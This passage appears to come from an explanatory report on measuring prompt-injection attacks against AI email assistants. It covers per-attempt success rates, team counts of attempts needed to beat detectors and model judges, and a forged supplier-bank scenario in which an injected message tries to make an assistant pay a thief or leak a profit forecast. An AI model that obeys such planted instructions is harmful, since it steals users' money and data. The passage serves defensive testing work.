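PromptArmor offered the best balance of security and usefulness in Chang and colleagues' experiment, but it failed about three-quarters of the time against more deceptive attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed the Sanitizer themselves, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison between the two defences. But they also showed that the Sanitizer was vulnerable, even though it had blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks.

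A rate per attempt can also look low when the risk is high. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. For ten attempts it is 18%, and for 100 it is 87%. Even at the 0.5% per attempt that Claude Opus 4.5 allowed in the public competition, 50 independent attempts would give an attacker a 22% chance.

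Real attempts aren't independent. If an assistant always resists 98% of attack texts and always obeys the other 2%, a text that fails once will still fail if it is sent 50 times. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many teams succeeded. In the scenario where the attacker had to steal a profit forecast from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually succeeded against a text-based detector, and 17% succeeded against all the defences combined. Averaged over all scenarios, successful teams failed 89 times before first getting past the text-based detector and 506 times before first getting past a model acting as judge. Both numbers varied enormously between teams.

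A test report should therefore give the success rate along with how many attempts the attacker had, what they knew about the defences, and what feedback they got after each failure. In the supplier thread, 50 attempts might be more than a thief could make against one company, since the user would probably notice. But a thief who sends one message to each of 50 companies with the same assistant gets 50 attempts without anyone seeing more than one.

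### Intended and observed effects

Chang and colleagues label each attack by what the attacker wanted and separately report what the assistant did, so the label stays the same when someone runs the case on another model. If testers labelled attacks only by outcome, an attack designed to leave the user's task intact would look disruptive whenever a weak model failed the task for reasons unrelated to the attack.

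In the forged version of the supplier pair, the attack is meant to make the assistant pay the thief. The assistant might instead pay the old account, save the new number for later, or tell the user that the supplier has changed banks. None of these counts as a success for the attack, but each breaks the policy or could lead to harm, so the tester should record it.

The assistant might also stop before it reaches the payment. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the judge found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. They warn against treating this as resistance, because the runs hit a spending limit before finishing.
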